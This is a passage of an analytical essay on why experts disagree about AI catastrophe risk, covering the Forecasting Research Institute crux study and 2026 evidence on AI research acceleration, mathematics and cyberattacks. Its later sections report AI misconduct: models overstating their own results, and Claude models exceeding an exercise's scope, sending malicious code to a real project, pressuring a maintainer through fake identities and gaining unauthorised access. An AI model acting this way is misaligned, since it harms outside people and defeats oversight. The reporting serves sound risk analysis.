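| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions that 100 experts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 |

Going from 100 signatures to 1,171 adds almost nothing if the signers are all the same kind of expert. When their errors have a correlation of 0.3, even a million experts would be worth no more than 3.33 independent ones. Mixing different kinds of experts helps much more. If 50 of the 100 signers came from companies and 50 from universities, and the two groups' errors were unrelated, together they would be worth about 6.4 independent experts.

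The 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the true figure for AI risk until there are outcomes to compare with the estimates. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since experts may agree because the evidence is clear. A shared background doesn't reveal it either. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career, and the two now disagree completely about the danger. The formula also covers only errors that vary between groups of experts. If the whole profession errs in the same direction, a larger sample will too.

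## Find what would change each side's mind

One way to find out what would bring experts to agree is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change what a person believes about the larger dispute. The answer to a useful crux must be uncertain, because people learn nothing from an answer they were already sure of. It must also matter to at least one side, and it helps if it will come soon.

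In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute made the most careful search so far for what would change each side's mind. Its 2022 tournament had ended with the sceptics and the concerned still far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project and its results.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned experts, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

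The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern and could question experts who took the risk seriously, so that case was probably considered more thoroughly than the case against it.

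The estimates hardly moved. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the growing political response to AI that spring, so the arguments account for only part of this small convergence.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer term, or disagreed about how to reason about the future in general.

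Misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone is hard, that extinction would require many separate failures, and that the case for it rested on theory. The concerned attributed the same points to them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed at least one gap. The concerned had put first the argument that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version of their case left it out. People can also summarise an argument without grasping why others find it persuasive. But after 80 hours of work, it is hard to argue that these sceptics hadn't heard the case.

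### A crux in numbers

Participants and organisers listed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, to test whether the two sides expected different events by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event did not happen.

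The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR (then known as ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

An invented pair of forecasters shows how such a question works. A concerned forecaster at 20% gives this finding a 30% chance, and would move to 30% if it came. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances, so the estimate after a "no" must be 15.7%:

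20% = (0.3 × 30%) + (0.7 × 15.7%)

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% gives the finding a 5% chance, and would raise the estimate to 1% if the finding appeared. By the same rule, the sceptic would lower the estimate to about 0.07% if it did not.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| After a "yes" | 30% | 1% | 29 | 30 |
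| After a "no" | 15.7% | 0.074% | 15.6 | 213 |

A "yes" makes the two disagree more in percentage points, but brings them much closer as a ratio. A "no" does the opposite.

Percentage points are the better measure for deciding what to do. A policy that would halve the risk would remove 10 percentage points if the concerned forecaster is right, but only 0.06 if the sceptic is right. After a "yes", the two would disagree more than before about how much such a policy is worth.

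Ratios show how each person reads the evidence better than percentage points do. The "yes" multiplies the sceptic's odds of catastrophe by 8.4 and the concerned forecaster's by only 1.7. The sceptic had thought the finding very unlikely in a safe world, so treats it as strong evidence of danger, while the concerned forecaster had thought it fairly likely even then. The sceptic's estimate moves by less than one percentage point, which could be mistaken for stubbornness.

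The averaging rule also means that nobody can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. Someone at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a greater chance would mean that today's estimate was already too low. Each person in the example therefore expects only the other's estimate to change on average. By the sceptic's odds, the average gap once the answer is known will be 16.3 points. By the concerned forecaster's odds, it will be 19.6, almost the same as now.

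### How much a question is worth

The institute used two measures. The "value of information" is the average amount by which an answer would change one person's view. If the present estimate is p and the new one would be q, the size of the change is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The question's value is the average of this quantity for "yes" and for "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. With base-10 logarithms, the formula reproduces the values in the institute's examples. The institute also divides the question's value by that of a perfect question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. The invented question is worth 2.5% of a perfect one to the concerned forecaster and 7.8% to the sceptic.

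The "value of discrimination" is how much, on average, the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. It also uses logarithms, and it weights the possible answers by the geometric mean of the two people's odds, so that the weights don't depend on only one person's forecast.

Two real participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, were the median pair on the evaluator question. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. (Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 1.0 point, because the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure.)

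This was one of the best questions anyone found. It would help mainly by making the concerned a little less worried if years passed without the finding. A "yes" would make the sceptics much more worried, but their median estimate of its probability was only 1%.

Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median sceptic would ignore that news, so the groups would probably disagree more once the question was answered.

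The answers to several popular questions would not change the mind of the median participant on either side. One was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year. Another was whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of AI systems pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation. Some participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce to be strong evidence.

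All these figures are rough. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to move to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. On a version of the question that participants considered for about an hour, the median was 17%, below where most of them had started. Concerned participants also often expected new policies to change their estimates very little, yet some lowered them substantially that spring because of politicians' interest. People are evidently not very good at predicting what will change their minds. The study also tested each question separately, so several surprises together might change estimates far more than any one of them would.

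### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The two groups had similar expectations about powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that beats human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Participants named the year they expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said "never".

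Judging by these answers, the sceptics think powerful AI is possible, contrary to the common picture of them. They gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. A system that is better than people in 95% of domains may still need them in the rest, as driverless cars needed human help with unusual situations. AI may also need robots to gain power over the physical world, and robots may lag far behind software. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a joint decision to hold back. The concerned put that chance at 4%.

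The two groups agree about 2100 partly because the date is so distant. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 can both put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 90%. But a difference in arrival dates within this century can explain only a small part of the 405-year gap. Most of it must come from different views about what powerful AI could do and what people would let it do.

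The groups came closer again when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harm. Besides extinction, the harms now included AI halving the human population or reducing people's average rating of their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
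| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The sceptics did not think AI was harmless. Several considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. But nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and an estimate of 30% over that period may mean little more than "quite possibly". The difference between the two sides' estimates for the years before 2100 also matters a lot in practice, because people who expect the danger in 2300 have time to learn more before they act.

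### Arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues also thought the two groups reasoned differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. According to the report, the concerned were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, but the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for prediction.

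Each side could accuse the other of relying on a long chain of events. The sceptics said that extinction requires people to build an extremely capable system, the system to acquire dangerous goals, every safeguard to fail, and the system to find a way to kill everyone. Five such steps, each with an even chance, would make extinction only 3% likely. But some of the concerned said that survival requires researchers to solve alignment, companies to be careful, and governments to cooperate, and five steps like these would make survival just as unlikely.

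Multiplying the chances of each step can't settle which outcome should count as the default. That depends on whether every step is necessary and whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

One of the forum readers pointed out that a taste for long arguments is a difference in worldview only if people concerned about AI also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they make an exception for AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader thought the difference came from the burden of proof. A sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, but someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps.

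A third reader accepted this but said it did not help the concerned side's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. The reader also thought that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was a very bad sign for the argument. It is a bad sign, but superforecasters had been slow to foresee AI's progress in 2022, so their resistance is somewhat weaker evidence here than it would be on most subjects.

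The evaluator question appealed to both sides partly because answering it would replace some of the theory with an observation. A sceptic who distrusts the argument that machines will resist shutdown can still accept a demonstration that a machine is able to resist it.

### The 2023 questions in 2026

Most of the questions run until the end of 2030, so in 2026 an observer can sometimes confirm a "yes" but not yet a "no".

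The strongest public evidence for a "yes" on the evaluator question is the attack on Hugging Face by two OpenAI models, disclosed in July 2026. But a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do three things in the wild, and breaking into one company does not show that a model can also support itself and avoid deactivation. METR's much-discussed report of November 2026 was about a different ability, how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The question is therefore still open, although a sceptic who gave a "yes" a 1% chance in 2023 has good reason to give it more now.

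The same incident is relevant to another question, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The study's list of such behaviour includes autonomous hacking. The July attack seems to qualify, but the answer also depends on whether OpenAI disabled the models or only fixed the test.

The answer to the question about alignment researchers looks likely to be "no". Paul Christiano, one of the five, now gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Nate Soares, whose institute is devoted to the danger, is also one of the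 five. If neither reports that his estimate has halved, the other three would all have to report this for the answer to be "yes". A "no" would make the concerned side more worried but wouldn't change the sceptics' minds.

A surprising advance in mathematics has not settled the dispute. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, wrote in August that AI had been proving dozens of obscure theorems, so in any ordinary sense it has solved such problems. Yet the participants had said that this would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

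Even an AI success that seems clear can be hard to score. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer, Cotra decided the forecast had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than it first looked.

The evidence that changed minds in 2026 was about AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people reconsidered their forecast dates after METR's November report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that after three months of debating the question and watching AI progress in fields where answers are easy to check, he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

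The closest question from 2023 was whether an AI would write better AI-writing software without being asked and deploy it without permission. The people who changed their minds in 2026 did so because AI was speeding up research that its developers had asked it to do. They changed their minds mainly about timing, and someone can move their predicted date years earlier without becoming any more certain that the result will be a disaster.

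### Erdil and Kokotajlo

The same issue divided Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, when they talked on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than that (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

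Both thought this difference was not huge, and that either number was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also agreed that governments should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome will require a global treaty. Erdil is a sceptic only by comparison with Kokotajlo. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI was three decades away, but Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040.

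Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI systems get better at AI research while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each generation of systems uses those resources more efficiently to build a better one, until perhaps ten years of progress have happened in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

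They also disagreed about how future AI systems, far more numerous and capable than people, would treat humanity. Today's systems mostly seem nice, but the two men differed over how much we can infer from that about much more powerful ones. Another year of nice behavior from chatbots won't help resolve this disagreement unless they first agree on what it would show.

Kokotajlo and Erdil each ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Erdil's predictions are easy to check, but they don't distinguish well between the two views, because anyone who expects superintelligence should also expect AI to be able to fold laundry.

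An intelligence explosion is a much better test. If one happens before 2029, the likelihood ratio will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 (0.5/0.2). If none happens, it will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5). Neither result would be decisive by itself, but an outsider would learn more from either than from most of the questions from 2023.

Full automation of AI research in 2027 would be an earlier sign, but it would not settle the disagreement, because Erdil mainly doubts how far AI could then improve itself. A more direct test is how much faster AI improves once machines do the research, with no more computing power than before. If the research became fully automated but progress sped up only modestly, Kokotajlo would have been right about automation, but Erdil's doubts about an intelligence explosion would have been correct.

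## Test both views against the evidence of 2026

Concerned researchers usually expect a catastrophe to follow from a chain of five developments: AI automates AI research, progress speeds up, AI surpasses experts in every field, AI systems gain the means to act on the world at scale, and people fail to keep control of them. Both sides often treat evidence about one link as evidence about the whole chain. But a system that writes excellent software may be bad at running a hospital, and one that surpasses every expert may still follow people's instructions.

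Some disasters require only part of the chain. Criminals could use AI to attack a power grid even if AI never improves itself, and people could lose control of a system that is expert only at hacking. A sceptic who finds a weak link has shown that the worst scenarios are less likely, but still has to consider the harms that don't depend on that link.

### Whether AI can do AI research

The best-known evidence is METR's time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

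To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the system works alone for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean the system has an even chance at every 27-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

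The people METR pays also start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who had worked on it for a year might need much less time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire.

Two outside analyses have tested the statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, including the attempts that people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one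 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This casts doubt on some of the early progress, but little on the recent gains, which are all above 30 minutes.

For a forecast, the doubling time matters much more than the exact horizon. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours, so reaching it would take 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028. If doublings slowed to seven months, the average pace since 2019, they would take until the middle of 2030. But if today's horizons are 2.3 times too long, the 2028 date would be only about four months later.

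The larger problem is that few tasks in real research have checkable answers. METR added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best when a computer can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may be temporary.

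In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure how much the difference matters. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about the same models' performance on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's.

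A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would be about 18 months behind. Naam's observation that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October is more damaging to the forecasts. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months is a short period on which to base a trend, so the figure for the next four months will be more informative than further argument about the 33-fold gap.

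Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

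This is good evidence that public models could not replace leading researchers in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence of how far behind they were. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have found it either. One method is also a small sample. A useful repeat would cover several unpublished methods and give human teams the same time and money.

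The two sets of results can be reconciled, because METR's tasks show that AI can carry out long, well-specified technical work, while Epoch AI's test required it to decide what was worth trying. A laboratory can have human researchers choose the experiments and such models run them. AI could therefore speed up research a good deal before it can do any of it alone.

### Whether progress is speeding up

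METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether this was happening. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

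The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment and gives several versions of the result.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
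| The same, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR could not confidently explain the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and the best models are approaching the maximum score on some of its tests.

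Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. A single jump would not show that AI was speeding up its own development. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading because they continue the faster trend.

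Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticised the redactions, so its judgement deserves more weight than a company's announcement, but less than data that other people could analyse.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for this to be true. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

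1. **Algorithms must improve more than twice as fast.** A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each used to provide half of the growth. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
2. **Researchers must speed up more than algorithms do.** Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. Tripling it with no extra experiments takes nine times as much work.
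3. **Ideas get harder to find.** When researchers progress faster, they use up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more work to keep up the new pace.

Cotra roughly estimates that AI makes each researcher ten times as fast. Anthropic's employees had informally reported a speedup of about twelve times, which seems to confirm her estimate.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning and published an explanation of METR's findings that largely endorsed them, but he changed his mind after two weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the figure of twelve comes from polls that employees answered with emoji on the messaging service Slack. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. AI had helped Tadepalli write his own review in eight hours instead of a working week, and he might have reported a fivefold speed-up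 if asked, although AI had not made the rest of his work five times as fast.

He then argued that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them before giving up its best models. This fits a rule that a team's progress rises with the square root of its size, so that it takes 49 people to match one person working seven times as fast. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. They typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, the newest models make them only about 1.3 times as fast.

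The OpenAI survey has faults too. It covers a different company, and researchers may hesitate to say they would trade away most of their colleagues. It also leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, after the acceleration began, so any help it gave is part of the speed-up that needs explaining. The true figure for Anthropic could easily be well above 1.3 and well below 10.

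METR's other research supports this caution about self-reports. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates can differ because people can save hours on a task that was not worth many hours. Earlier that month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and judged that the results were little evidence about risk. An experiment would be better, but METR (2026) reported in February that its latest one was unreliable, largely because many developers refused to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that they value the tools, but it doesn't show how much faster the tools make them.

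Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used to test ideas. Tadepalli cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of experimental computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased its computing power for experiments, because more productive researchers can make better use of them.

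These explanations don't account for everything. Tadepalli calculates that a speed-up like the one OpenAI's researchers implied would make progress about 1.1 times as fast. Multiplying that by 1.24 gives less than 1.4, which is well short of the 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic but close to its figure for all developers. He expects AI's real contribution to be larger than 1.1. Ordinary causes may be enough to explain an acceleration nearer 1.4, but if the true figure is 1.9, AI is probably causing much of it.

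The cause of Anthropic's speed-up matters for the software-only explosion that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about. If the speed-up depends on extra computing power as well as better AI researchers, the loop can go only as fast as the company obtains more chips, electricity and money.

Google DeepMind's recent success is another reason to doubt that internal AI is already decisive in research. Tadepalli had thought the company was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. If so, the gap should have grown, but DeepMind's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. He admits that DeepMind could still be behind on unreleased models.

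Cotra's most alarming conclusion, that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, holds only if the acceleration compounds. One year at roughly double speed can't show whether it will, because that year could also reflect a lasting but one-time increase in speed, or a temporary gain from automating the easiest parts of research. METR's staff found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

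### Whether AI will surpass experts in every field

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence that AI can surpass experts outside software. In September, an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. In November, Claude helped prove another of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams thinks the Riemann proof may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

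Nobody could have found these proofs by looking them up. At least in mathematics, they refute the claim that AI can only rearrange what people have written. LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics when he said in October that today's systems mostly replay existing knowledge.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work, without needing a laboratory, patients or customers. By contrast, a hospital manager who reorganises a ward may wait a year for the results and still not know whether the reorganisation caused them. Success in mathematics therefore shows how far AI can go with quick and reliable feedback, but not how soon it will manage without that feedback.

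Patel's forecast for 2030 rests largely on progress in mathematics and other checkable fields. For it to come true, the methods behind that progress must also work in fields without automatic checking, or researchers must find new ones that do. He has good reason to move his date closer, because he underestimated how fast AI would improve where checking is easy. The results provide much less evidence about how far AI still has to go.

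In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Tadepalli objects that this evidence covers only one of the forecast's two steps. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI can do this, but think further progress will depend on data from the outside world. An automated researcher can improve a model's code in a day, but it may have to wait months to learn whether the model gave good advice about a factory.

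An example with invented numbers shows how much this objection matters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research in time, and a 70% chance that general superiority will follow before 2028 if it does. Multiplied together, these give a forecast of 49%, in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. A second forecaster agrees about the first step but gives the second only a 20% chance, for a forecast of 14%. If new evidence of automation raised both forecasters' estimates for the first step to 90%, the second forecaster's overall forecast would rise only to 18%, even though that person had taken the evidence into account.

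Those who are concerned can reply that automated researchers would work on the bottleneck, looking for ways to learn from less data or build better simulations. A million copies of a leading researcher might well find some. But AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to solve this problem, and they have made much less progress on it than on programming. Few people know how quickly general superiority would follow, so estimates of 20% and 70% are both defensible.

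Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows development. His estimate deserves attention because he has worked for years on making AI safe, but it also depends on the uncertain step from AI research to everything else. Multiplying that one-in-three chance by his 50% chance of disaster would not give the risk for the coming year, because he did not limit the 50% to a year.

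### Whether AI can act on the world at scale

Cyberattacks are the clearest case. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses for them to find, and both models did original security research during the attacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

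This nearly passes the cyberattack test suggested earlier. That test required success in five of ten attempts for $10,000 each, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at a median cost of $168. But the test also required a professional security team to defend the network, and nobody defended this one. A setup error had also given the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse. A sceptic who gave the suggested question a 10% chance of "yes" by the end of 2028 should now give it a considerably higher chance, but not treat it as settled.

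Defenders can also use these models. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software in 2026, and a company can repair a weakness once somebody reports it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how fast organisations install repairs. Slow adoption, which sceptics usually find reassuring, increases the danger here.

Outside computing, the sceptics' case is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of changing organisations to use them. It compares AI to electricity, which took almost forty years to show up in productivity statistics after the first power stations opened. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged whole factories.

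Companies are buying AI quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. This growth is very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is an impressive demonstration with few customers. But revenue measures what customers spend, and a firm can subscribe to a programming assistant in an afternoon without changing how it makes decisions. Rapid sales growth is therefore compatible with the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

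Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't cover the first stage, when AI companies use new models in their own research. Anthropic can do this as soon as a model works, with no regulator to satisfy and hardly any customers to persuade. If AI research speeds up greatly inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere won't stop it. Slow adoption might even leave the public and governments with little experience of powerful systems when they arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor do treat recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to their framework, so evidence of faster research at Anthropic is directly relevant to their view.

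Physical limits would constrain even superintelligent software. It would still need machines to build a factory, and experiments on living cells would still take as long as the cells take to grow. It could hire, persuade or deceive people into acting for it, so a shortage of robots would not leave it powerless. But taking over the world's industry would require far more than persuasion, and anyone who expects that to happen within months should explain where the machines would come from.

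### Whether people can keep control

A capable system is dangerous by itself only if it acts against people's wishes and they fail to stop it. Incidents in 2026 showed that some systems do act against people's wishes. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case it sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it.

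Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems without permission. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then used software to search about 481 million records of its models' behaviour and found no other cases as serious.

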